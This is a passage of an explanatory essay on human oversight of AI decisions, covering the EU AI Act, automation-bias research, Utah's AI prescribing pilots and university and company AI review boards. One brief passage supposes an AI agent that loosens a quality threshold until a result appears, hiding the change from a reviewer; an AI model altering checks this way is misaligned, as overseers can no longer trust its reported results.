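
For each reviewer, protocols would be randomly assigned to conditions and presented in random order. The study would produce 300 readings of flawed protocols per condition, about enough to distinguish reviewers who catch 70% of flaws from those who catch 80%. If each protocol took an hour, a reviewer would need about three working days.

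The researchers should record how many flaws reviewers caught, how many needless changes they demanded in the sound protocols, and how long they took. In the fourth condition, the researchers should also compare reviewers' decisions before and after seeing the report. The trial still needs the condition with no model as a baseline, because reviewers who know that a model will check their work may read less carefully before making their first decision.

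The trial would need new protocols, because any recent model has probably been trained on accounts of famous cases such as the hexamethonium study. People should write the flaws, adapting some from real problems that boards missed. At least two experts who haven't seen the model's output should agree that each flaw is serious. If possible, the trial should test models from two companies, since one company's model may happen to be good or bad at finding the flaws the researchers chose.

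Testing whether reviewers lose their skills would take longer than three days of reading. Half the reviewers could use the model in their daily work for six months while the other half worked without it. Both groups would then read a new set of protocols without the model. If the first group caught noticeably fewer flaws, boards would have a good reason to keep some reviews free of AI, even if the model improved every review in which they used it.

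The best order for one reviewer may not be the best for a committee, where one member's reaction to the model can influence everyone else. A second trial could give the same protocols to whole committees. The UK's Health Research Authority has run its own comparison exercises and would know how to run such a trial.

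## Human checks on AI decisions: the EU AI Act and Utah's prescribing pilots

Most AI systems that make decisions about people never go before an ethics committee. Lawmakers who want a human check on such a system usually require someone to monitor it or approve its output during routine use. The European Union's AI Act does this for hiring, credit scoring, policing and other uses it classes as high-risk. The US state of Utah does it for prescriptions, and loosens the check as the system handles more of them.

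### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is going wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
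- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a button or something similar

Another article makes the organization that uses the system give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to cover most of the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, the requirements apply from 2 August 2028.

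In one respect an overseer has more power than an expedited reviewer on an IRB, because she can reject an output alone. But a study can't start until the IRB approves it, whereas Article 14 mostly requires only that somebody be able to step in. By itself, it would let a bank's software turn down loan applications all night with nobody reading them, as long as competent staff could monitor the software and reverse its decisions. (EU data protection law separately limits fully automated decisions.)

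The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a security camera to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users, are exempt where EU or national law considers this rule disproportionate.

Since both people have to confirm the match, one objection stops it. If each has a 30% chance of noticing that a match is wrong, two people working separately will stop 51% of wrong matches. The seven silent voters in an earlier example would stop only 13%. The two checkers will also block more correct matches. If each wrongly doubts one in ten correct matches, together they will block 19% of them.

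That calculation assumes that the second person's answer doesn't depend on the first's. The Act doesn't specify whether she may see the first answer before giving her own. Its preamble suggests that a log of the two verifications could be enough, but a log can't show that both people looked at the face.

### Do people catch the errors?

Awareness of automation bias is a strange thing to require, since it is hard to measure and may not help much. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included evaluating AI output critically. They then diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of them got the advice unaltered and scored 85% on average. The other half got advice in which the researchers had planted errors for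 three of the six cases, and they averaged 73%. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the planted errors lowered the second group's average on the other three by about 23 points.

Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%.

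Article 14 also aims to protect fundamental rights, including protection from discrimination. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested whether human oversight provides that protection, in a study for the European Commission's research centre. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. This is less surprising than the medical results, because discrimination usually becomes visible only across many decisions and is hard to see when checking them one at a time.

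The design of the review task also affects how many AI errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to correct any suggestion they flagged as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. Paying for accuracy made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. An organization that wants objections should therefore make objecting easy. A doctor who can approve a prescription with one click but must write a paragraph to stop it has much the same incentive as the expedited reviewer who must justify extra scrutiny in writing.

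Adding a second person may not help if the two work together. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone on simulated flight tasks. Crews were just as likely to follow a wrong instruction from the automation, and just as likely to miss a problem it hadn't flagged. Training about automation bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), Chiang, Lu and colleagues had groups and individuals predict whether defendants would reoffend. The groups relied on the model more, whether it was right or wrong, though their decisions were somewhat fairer by one measure.

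Both experiments are closer to a committee discussion than to the AI Act's two separate verifications. They suggest that a panel may not resist a model's influence any better than a single reader does. However, the participants were not ethics reviewers, and none faced a real patient or applicant. A doctor whose name is on a prescription may read more carefully than a volunteer, but she may also read less carefully when she has many prescriptions to review in a day.

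### Green's objection

Such results led Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, to argue that oversight rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight. The policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors, but the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. An agency can still point to the human check when someone objects to the algorithm, and so adopt a system it could not otherwise have defended. When something goes wrong, the employee who approved the output takes the blame, although she had little control over the system.

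Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and to provide evidence that the planned human check works. The public would then get to review and approve the plan.

His argument depends on what would have happened without the check. A benefits system might wrongly cut off 100 people a year, with staff catching 40 of the errors. If the agency would have used the system anyway, the staff save 40 people from harm. If the agency adopted the system because of the promise of human review, the policy has led to 60 wrongful cuts, which should be compared with the number under the old procedure. The staff's error rate isn't enough to tell which case applies. That depends on politics inside the agency, which may be why people who agree about the experiments still disagree about the rules.

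Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) offer a partial reply in *Humans in the Loop*, which lists nine roles that a person can play in an automated decision. Correcting errors is only one of them. A person can also take responsibility, slow a process down or treat someone with dignity, for example by listening to them. A benefits officer who rarely overrules the software may still be worth having for these reasons. But they don't justify Article 14, under which the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so that catching errors is the main job.

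In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of AI*, Laux (2023) proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. His principles include requiring overseers to justify their decisions, limiting their time in office and having them decide collectively. This closely describes a research ethics committee. The Hopkins and Coast boards decided collectively and had written rules, but this did not ensure that their members did the work, so Laux's principles also need some way to test that.

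Green's remedy also has a practical difficulty. An agency can't easily provide evidence that a human check works on a new system before the system is in use. It could run experiments with old cases. It could also start small, as Utah has chosen to do, with every output checked, and collect evidence as it goes.

### Utah's three stages

A 2024 law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend particular state rules so that a company can test an AI product. The first medical pilot began in January 2026 with Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including ones for diabetes, high blood pressure and depression. It can't change a dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets out three stages of review. Another company, Legion Health, has a similar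 plan for patients who are stable on psychiatric drugs, according to the office.

The pilot that began in October 2026 goes further, because the software writes initial prescriptions. Nolla Health's app examines photographs of a patient's face, asks about medical history and chooses from a list of approved topical acne treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's stages.

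| | Doctronic, renewals | Legion Health, psychiatric renewals | Nolla Health, new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each one first | 250 patients | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient, with daily reviews |
| A doctor reviews a sample | 5–10% each month | Random sample each month | Sample each week |

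The human check on Nolla's AI loosens soonest, although starting a treatment usually takes more judgement than continuing one. That is defensible for acne creams. A patient whose skin reacts badly can stop using the cream, so a doctor who finds the mistake the next day can still prevent most of the harm. Reviewing a decision afterwards helps much less when a patient should have stopped taking a diabetes drug, because the review mostly protects later patients.

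All three plans also send some cases to a person at every stage. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Nolla refers severe or complex acne to a doctor. Doctronic's software must refer cases with conflicting information or signs of a complication, and both patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor. Legion's triggers for referral include pregnancy and any sign of suicidal thoughts or mania.

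### The first results

Doctronic was still in its first stage seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. At least one doctor considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the software recommended it.

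The method behind the 97% figure favored the software. A second doctor read only the cases in which the first had hesitated, so a second opinion could raise the figure but never lower it. If a renewal had needed two approvals, as a face match does under the AI Act, the figure could not have been above 91%. The doctors also relied on information the software had gathered. If it failed to ask about a new medicine, both doctors could miss an interaction like the one in the earlier stomach bleed example.

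On the other hand, the doctors did not approve everything, and some of their hesitation may have been excessive. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks. The software itself was cautious, and doctors judged 31% of its referrals unnecessary. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state welcomed this caution and wasn't rushing to reduce it.

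Doctronic's own doctors did these reviews. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarizes a commentary by the health law scholar Michelle Mello, who noted that the pilot began without a plan for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had attacked the system and found potential weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to hurt ordinary users.

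### The board that learned afterwards

In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot and complained that it had heard about the agreement only after the fact. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, arguing that a renewal requires a doctor to reassess the patient. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) made a similar case in May, pointing out that lab work may be overdue or a new drug may interact with the one being renewed.

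The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said the pilot was already operating safely because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. It added that practising specialists had vetted the plan and that the board's role was advisory, and it objected that the board members had acted outside a public meeting.

This is very close to what Green describes, since officials answered an objection to the system by pointing to the person checking it. Their answer was fairly good in this case, because doctors checked each prescription before it was issued and did not immediately agree with about one in 11 recommended renewals. The answer will be much weaker in the third stage, when a doctor reads at most one renewal in ten. If the board still objects then, the state will have to rely on the data from the first two stages.

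The state seems to have learned from the dispute. It set up a joint working group with the board, and Nolla worked with the board before launching. Mello had also criticized Doctronic for disclaiming liability in its terms of service. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the system's output. This addresses part of Green's worry about blame, because the company can't use its terms to leave the patient or the reviewing doctor with the cost.

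Utah cannot settle whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs FDA review. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised that question with ASCO AI in Oncology and said that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones.

### How much a clean record proves

If Nolla's doctors find no errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, the chance of 100 correct prescriptions in a row is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, and statisticians usually rule out only error rates that would make the observed result less likely than that. More generally, the highest error rate *p* that is still plausible after *n* clean cases solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly 3/*n*.

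This assumes that the doctors notice every error. If they notice only half, which is slightly better than the very experienced radiologists did when given wrong suggestions, the highest plausible rate doubles.

| Cases with no error found | Highest plausible error rate if doctors notice every error | If they notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 250 (Doctronic, first stage) | 1.2% | 2.4% |
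| 500 (Nolla, first two stages) | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, first two stages) | 0.24% | 0.48% |

An error rate of 0.6% would be tolerable for a cream that dries the skin, but among 10,000 people renewing prescriptions for diabetes drugs, it would mean 60 wrong renewals.

The calculation also holds only if the cases are independent and later patients resemble the first ones. A system can be excellent on average but bad for a small group. If one patient in 20 has a skin condition that looks like acne in photographs, the first 100 patients will include about five of them. Even if the system gets all five right, its error rate for that group could be as high as 45%. A company that wants to loosen the check for everyone should therefore have to show enough cases from each group for which the system might plausibly give wrong answers.

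Under Doctronic's agreement, doctors review all 1,000 renewals in the second stage, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10%. If they found no errors, 1,000 reviews would rule out error rates above about 0.3%, while 100 would rule out only those above 3%.

### Agreement as a pass mark

The state told the medical board that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before it moves to the second stage. The case-review plan in the agreement lists what the company will measure, including how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no required figures. Legion's plan, however, requires a doctor agreement rate above 98% for its first 250 renewals, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. Doctronic's 91% would fall short of that, as would its more generous 97%. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of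 its recommendations before the pilot, which would also fall short.

A fixed pass mark is an improvement, because nobody can lower it quietly once the results come in. But the mark is based on agreement, and careless doctors agree more, so a worse human check would lead the state to conclude sooner that it can do without one. To pass, Legion can have at most four disagreements in 250. If 4% of its renewals were wrong and the doctors noticed every error, it would have about a 3% chance of passing. If they noticed only half, its chance would rise to 44%.

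Planting some wrong renewals among the real ones would show how reliable the doctors' agreement with the software is as evidence. The doctors could also decide a random fifth of the cases before seeing the software's recommendation, much as an ethics board would have to keep deciding some cases without its AI tool.

### Risk, record or chance

Utah's pilots use three triggers for human review. Cases that look risky go to a doctor. The AI system's record determines how many of the other cases a doctor reads, and in the last stage the pilots choose those cases at random. Each trigger serves a different purpose, so an organization that uses only one will miss some problems.

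A hypothetical service handles 10,000 renewals a month and has enough doctors to read 500 of them. Its rules flag 500 cases as risky, and 4% of those decisions are wrong, which makes 20 errors. The other 9,500 cases have an error rate of 0.2%, which adds 19 more. If the doctors read the flagged cases, they see 20 of the 39 errors. If they read 500 cases at random, they see about two. Reading the flagged cases is therefore about ten times as effective for preventing harm this month.

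Now the company updates the software, and the error rate in routine cases rises to 2%, which means 190 errors a month among cases that nobody has flagged. Doctors who read only the flagged cases still see 20 errors and notice no change. A random sample of 500 cases would contain about ten errors instead of two, which is enough to alert somebody. The service needs both kinds of review, with doctors perhaps reading the 400 riskiest cases and a random sample of 100 from the rest.

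Small random samples reveal errors slowly. If 2% of cases contain errors, a sample of 20 has about a one-in-three chance of including at least one. A doctor who reads 20 a week would need eight weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At 1,000 prescriptions a week, about 160 patients would have received a wrong prescription by then. A sampling plan should therefore state how large a problem it's meant to find and how quickly, since "a weekly sample" could mean five files or 200.

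The record is the weakest trigger to use alone, because it describes the past. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that doctors have judged many of its referrals overcautious. The company also hopes to add injectable drugs. Either change could be sensible, but the results from the first 250 patients come from the old settings and drug list. Mello uses "scope creep" for the risk that a vendor changes a tool after adoption with less scrutiny than the tool faced at the start. Nolla's agreement requires all parties to sign any amendment to its plan. Under a stricter version of that rule, if a change affected which prescriptions the software approves, the software would return to the first stage for those prescriptions.

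Risk can also depend on the kind of action the software takes, which matters for AI agents because they carry out many steps in a row. *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics* (Ang, Lipovich and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter checks on decisions with larger scientific consequences. An agent doesn't need approval to repair a mistyped file path. But if it gets an empty result and loosens its quality threshold until something appears, it has changed the study, and a person who sees only the final, successful run won't know. An organization should decide beforehand which of such an agent's steps require approval.

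A system's record should be grounds for tightening human review as well as loosening it. Utah can modify or cancel a pilot at any time, but the officials who decide may have publicly defended it. An automatic rule would be quicker. For instance, two or more serious errors in any batch of 50 sampled prescriptions could trigger a return to approval by a doctor until someone finds the cause. A system with a serious error rate of 5% would trigger this rule in 72% of batches, and one with a rate of 0.5% in about 3%. The company would have to keep enough doctors available to resume full review, which is expensive, and a service that has grown to thousands of patients a week may have no doctors available to do it.

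## Review boards for AI: Stanford's funding gate and company committees

The EU and Utah require human checks that start when an AI system is ready for use. By then, its designers have made most of the choices that determine whom it might harm. Some universities and companies have therefore set up boards that review AI projects earlier, when changes are easier to make. Most of these boards borrow from the IRB but lack its legal authority, so each needs another way to make people wait for its answer and act on it.

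### A review that holds up the grant

Since 2020, Stanford University has required researchers who win certain grants from its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) to complete an Ethics and Society Review (ESR) before HAI pays them. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), who designed the review, describe its first year in *ESR*. They tied the review to funding because most AI research at Stanford proceeds without IRB review, but researchers often seek funding.

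Researchers submit a statement of about a page with their grant application. They describe the risks to society as a whole, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. For each risk, they propose a principle that people in their field should follow and explain how their own project applies it. In early statements, researchers often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the review's designers began to require a plan for dealing with it.

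HAI judges the applications on merit and forwards the ones it would like to fund to a faculty panel. At least two panelists read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They write anonymous comments for the researchers and score their concern from 1 to 5, though the researchers don't see the scores. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying projects. It clears some proposals immediately and asks the researchers behind the others to respond. The panel's chairs handle these exchanges, partly to avoid damaging relations between colleagues.

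According to Stanford University's instructions for applicants, the *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, the IRB deals with harm during a study and the ESR deals with harm after the research leaves the lab. The ESR panel could therefore consider a question that an IRB has to leave aside, such as whether hospitals would replace nurses with the blood-pressure chatbot.

The panel can delay a grant, but it can only recommend that HAI refuse one. If the panel and the researchers can't agree, HAI's leadership decides.

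### What the panel changed

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every project. The panel may have fixed the weak projects or accepted too little improvement, and the published cases suggest some of both.

One large project planned to build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers and whether the data would represent pupils from different backgrounds. It also worried that a tutor designed to maximize long-term engagement would focus on pupils who were likely to stay anyway and neglect those likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, test them with diverse groups and work with experts on educational equity, all of which could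 be checked later.

The panel asked less of a project on sensing stress at work, although employers could use such a sensor to monitor their staff. In their statement, the researchers promised only to take privacy and users' control seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, they described how they would protect data but not what would happen once a company sold the sensor. They eventually committed to explaining the privacy features of their design in every paper. The panel accepted this, although employers could still buy a sensor without those features.

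For 26 of the 35 small projects, the panellists raised at least one risk that the researchers hadn't mentioned. They did so even for projects that seemed fairly safe, including 18 of the 25 they cleared without asking for a response.

In a survey of researchers with small grants, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure, which is consistent with 15 out of 26 people. Nobody answered for 12 of the 35 projects. If the review influenced none of those, the share would fall to roughly 38%.

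The interviews suggest a smaller effect so far. Only four of 16 researchers could name a concrete change to their project, though one of those changes, a new research question centred on privacy, was large. Six others were so early in their projects that they could only predict that the review would influence them.

Although all the researchers were willing to repeat the review, 37% of those whose projects the panel had cleared immediately would do so only if HAI required it. Those who had to respond to the panel all said they would do it voluntarily, which is more impressive because they had done more work. But 73% of respondents thought the review made public criticism of their project less likely, so researchers could like it for that reason even if it protected no one else.

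Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure researchers' attitudes beforehand and that some people had applied because of the review. The survey also had no comparison group. It is good evidence that researchers will tolerate this kind of review, but weak evidence that the review prevents harm.

### When a weak answer becomes a model answer

Researchers' most consistent complaint was that they wanted more guidance. One medical researcher said that the panel hadn't helped with the hard part, deciding whether the benefits outweighed the harms. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes similar difficulties in an earlier experiment, in which nanoscientists had to list the risks of their work when applying for a grant. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety, very few mentioned environmental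 effects, and none mentioned future effects on society. Some said they felt "out of their depth".

Stanford now gives applicants a list of common risks with sample remedies. For sensors that an employer might use for surveillance, one sample remedy is to promote a privacy-protecting design in papers and talks. The panel accepted essentially the same promise from the stress-sensing project. Later applicants can copy it and reasonably expect to pass. A bank of past IRB decisions can spread weak approvals in the same way. Stanford could reduce the problem by noting beside each sample remedy whether anyone has found that it worked.

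By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, according to Stanford HAI's submission to the National Science Foundation (2024). The proposals accounted for more than $67 million. The risks raised most often were bias (80% of HAI projects), deliberate misuse (61%) and worsening inequality (60%). These figures reflect researchers' and panellists' concerns, and bias may rank first partly because everyone involved knows to look for it.

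The process worked well in a later case, in which researchers planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. After reading the sample risks, they realized that somebody could use it to design poisons. They offered to publicize the tool's proper uses and monitor its use, but the panel asked them to do more. The researchers consulted policymakers, industry and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the ESR for help, which then developed a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine. A reviewer who could only approve or refuse the project would probably not have led to this framework.

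The review is still running. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000 and requires a one-page ESR statement. Recipients' final reports must cover findings, impact, future plans and publications, but the call doesn't require them to say whether they kept their promises to the panel. The panel loses most of its leverage once HAI has paid the money. HAI could hold back the last tenth of each grant until the researchers report on whether they kept those promises.

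HAI could also test the review without exempting anyone from it. A random half of the winners could get the panel's comments before finalizing their research plans, and the other half could get them afterward and then revise. Before the second group revised, experts who didn't know which plans were which would count the safeguards in each. If 20% of the plans written without comments had a worthwhile safeguard, compared with 50% of those written with them, three years of grants would probably be enough to detect the difference.

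### Eight boards inside organizations

Companies don't have to publish anything about their internal boards, so interviews are the best source on how these boards work. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science between July and September 2023. Eight worked at organizations with a committee that reviews algorithms, and these committees varied widely in what they could do.

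| Sector | What the board reviews | Who decides | How it measures success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Depends on risk | Nobody; the board only advises | Not specified |
| Technology | Documentation | Nobody; the board only advises | Not yet decided |
| Health | Everything | Majority vote | Approvals, and problems caught before use |
| Health | Documentation | Unanimous vote | Not yet decided |
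| Health | Everything | The co-chairs | Tools registered, reviews and their outcomes |
| Health | Whatever developers ask it to | Nobody; the board only advises | Not specified |
| Finance | Everything, more closely if riskier | Consensus | Overdue problems |
| Finance | Everything, more closely if riskier | Consensus | No public failures |

The health board with co-chairs most resembles a hospital's research ethics committee. Its members include at least a regulatory expert, a biostatistician and an operational leader, and it brings in others when needed, such as a specialist in health equity or the chair of the IRB. Serving on the board is part of members' jobs. The board meets monthly and does further work between meetings and when a tool is about to be released. IRB review is a separate requirement. Leaving decisions to the co-chairs resembles expedited review, except that the co-chairs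 can also refuse approval.

One person in the health sector said approval could take more than a year for a tool used with electronic health records, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. These checkpoints give the board several chances to stop a tool or ask for changes before many patients depend on it. At one financial company, low-risk approvals could be almost instant, while complex ones took between two weeks and a month.

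No interviewee could say how well a board had to perform to count as successful. The measures in the table are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If a board catches ten problems one year and four the next, developers may have become more careful, or reviewers may have become less careful. An absence of public failures is even weaker evidence, because it also depends on luck and on whether anyone outside the company learns of the failures.

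Thirteen of the 17 interviewees said that responsible AI work conflicted with making money. One said that these teams are often among the first to be fired, because their successes are things that didn't happen. Most interviewees still wanted boards. Seven people whose organizations had no board thought one would be promising, and the only person who disagreed worked at a very small organization. Interviewees also preferred a board to a single official, who might be overworked, have a conflict of interest or leave.

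Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more effective ways for an organization to govern its AI. They may be right, but their evidence is the opinions of a few people, some of whom they recruited at a conference on fairness in AI. Nobody compared the harm done by companies with and without boards. The interviews also predate the spread of AI agents, which can take many actions between monthly board meetings.

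### Google's council and Axon's board

Two company boards collapsed publicly, which makes them easier to study than the eight anonymous ones. On 26 March 2019, Google announced an eight-person external council to advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, over her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew, and Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

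Axon, which sells Tasers and body cameras to police forces, set up its AI ethics board in 2018. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing such drones to stop school shootings. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned.

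| | Google's council | Axon's board |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed it | Google | Axon |
| What it could stop | Nothing | Nothing by itself; Axon could ignore its advice |
| What was published | The members' names; Google had promised a report on the discussions | Reports on facial recognition and licence-plate readers; a resignation statement |
| How it ended | Google dissolved it after nine days | Most members resigned after four years |

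Google's council failed because of who was on it. An IRB rarely has this problem, because few people outside the institution know its members' names, and its authority doesn't depend on their popularity. A council that relies mainly on its members' reputations can lose its credibility with one appointment. Google could have consulted its employees about the members before announcing them, although no list would have satisfied everyone.

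Axon's board had worked reasonably well. The company followed its advice on facial recognition, at some commercial cost, and let the board publish its reasons. But the arrangement depended on Axon's continued willingness to listen. The board could not delay an announcement, whereas an IRB can stop a project by refusing to approve it.

The resignations did have an effect. Axon paused the drone project within days, just before the members publicly announced they were leaving. Members of an advisory board can put pressure on a company by resigning if the public knows who they are and they don't depend on the company for their living. But they can do this only once, and the company then loses the people most likely to object.

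A company can also give a board binding power within a narrow area. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* contrasts Meta's Oversight Board, whose decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram are binding, with Microsoft's Aether committee, which advises the company's leaders. Companies rarely give a board the power to stop a product, probably because stopping one can cost a fortune, while restoring a post costs Meta little.

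### Should AI boards copy the IRB?

Reid Blackman, who advises companies on ethics, argued in a 2021 Harvard Business Review article, *If Your Company Uses AI, It Needs an Institutional Review Board*, that companies should copy the IRB. IEEE (2021), the engineers' professional association, listed the article as a resource. Blackman wants these review boards to have real authority over projects. In a later article, which The Living Library excerpts, he recommends including ethicists, lawyers, technologists, business strategists and "bias scouts". According to Fortune (2022), about 66% of people in a Brookings survey thought every company should have an AI review board.

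Companies have tended to copy the IRB's structure more readily than its authority. *Governing AI-driven health research* (Friesen, Douglas-Jones and colleagues, 2021) examines the IRB as a model for overseeing health research that uses AI, in companies as well as universities. In Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed*, Phoebe Friesen says that companies such as Facebook and Google's DeepMind adopted some features of university boards and left out others. Many of the new boards are "advisory, internal, and hidden from public view". Friesen and colleagues recommend giving members clear authority to approve research and making their decisions transparent.

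They would also base the trigger for review on how risky and uncertain a project is, rather than on whether it counts as research. Hospitals used one widely used algorithm to identify patients with complex needs who should get extra care, and it underestimated the needs of Black patients. No IRB had to review it because hospitals used it to manage care. A board with Friesen's trigger would have had to review it, but would still have needed someone to think of comparing patients by race.

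The University of Oxford is keeping its existing committees and adding to them. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop held there in March 2024 for researchers and committee members. Participants generally agreed that the committees' principles and procedures still apply to AI, and warned against treating every project that uses AI as high-risk. A study that uses AI only to turn its findings into art probably doesn't need review by a full committee. Oxford has since begun to set up a register of AI studies and a panel of specialists to advise its committees. It is also looking into a "rolling review" of projects likely to change a lot.

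Oxford's approach is cheaper than building a new board, and its committees can already refuse approval. But everyone who wrote the report took part in the workshop, and some of them may join the new panel, so the report isn't an independent assessment. The workshop made little progress on harm to society. Participants thought funders and organizations that control access to data might be better placed to judge it, which is close to what Stanford does.

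Whether the IRB is a good model depends mostly on three differences between research on people and AI systems in use.

### One approval, many decisions

A board can approve an AI system in much the same way that an IRB approves a study plan. The board in the blood-pressure example approved a plan that the doctor would apply to 60 patients, without deciding about each patient. The common objection that an IRB approves a study once, while an AI system makes decisions all day, is therefore mistaken about what an IRB approves.

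More importantly, a study has a planned size and an end. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to 1% of patients, a trial with 60 patients will probably put at most one at risk. A hospital group that uses the chatbot for 50,000 patients a year would put about 500 at risk, and a one-time approval would not stop that number from growing. The board could instead approve the system for a fixed number of patients, such as 2,000, or for six months, whichever comes first. To continue, the hospital group would have to show the board what had happened so far.

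Some boards already split approval into stages. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes a framework in which an IRB first approves only work on old, anonymized records, which can't affect anyone's care. The researchers must apply again, or get a modification approved, before moving to later stages. i2Insights (2026) proposes something similar for universities in general, with repeated review for projects whose risks change over time. The IRB model can therefore answer this objection, but it doesn't replace the checks on individual outputs, because a board that meets monthly won't notice a failure soon after it starts.

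### Authority without a law

The lack of legal authority is a more serious problem. A 2021 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine argues that AI boards adopt the idea of research review without the authority that makes it work. In the United States, that authority comes from the Common Rule. A company's board gets its authority from the company, which can withdraw it, as Google did.

Stanford's funding gate shows that review can be enforced without a law if somebody controls something the applicant needs. A hospital could refuse to buy software that its own board hasn't approved, and an insurer could refuse to cover it. Conferences can withhold publication. Prunkl and colleagues describe how NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, sent 13 papers to ethics advisers in 2020. It rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the researchers revise their discussion of the paper's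 impact or remove problematic data. But the researchers had already finished their work by then, and conferences have no such leverage over a company that never publishes.

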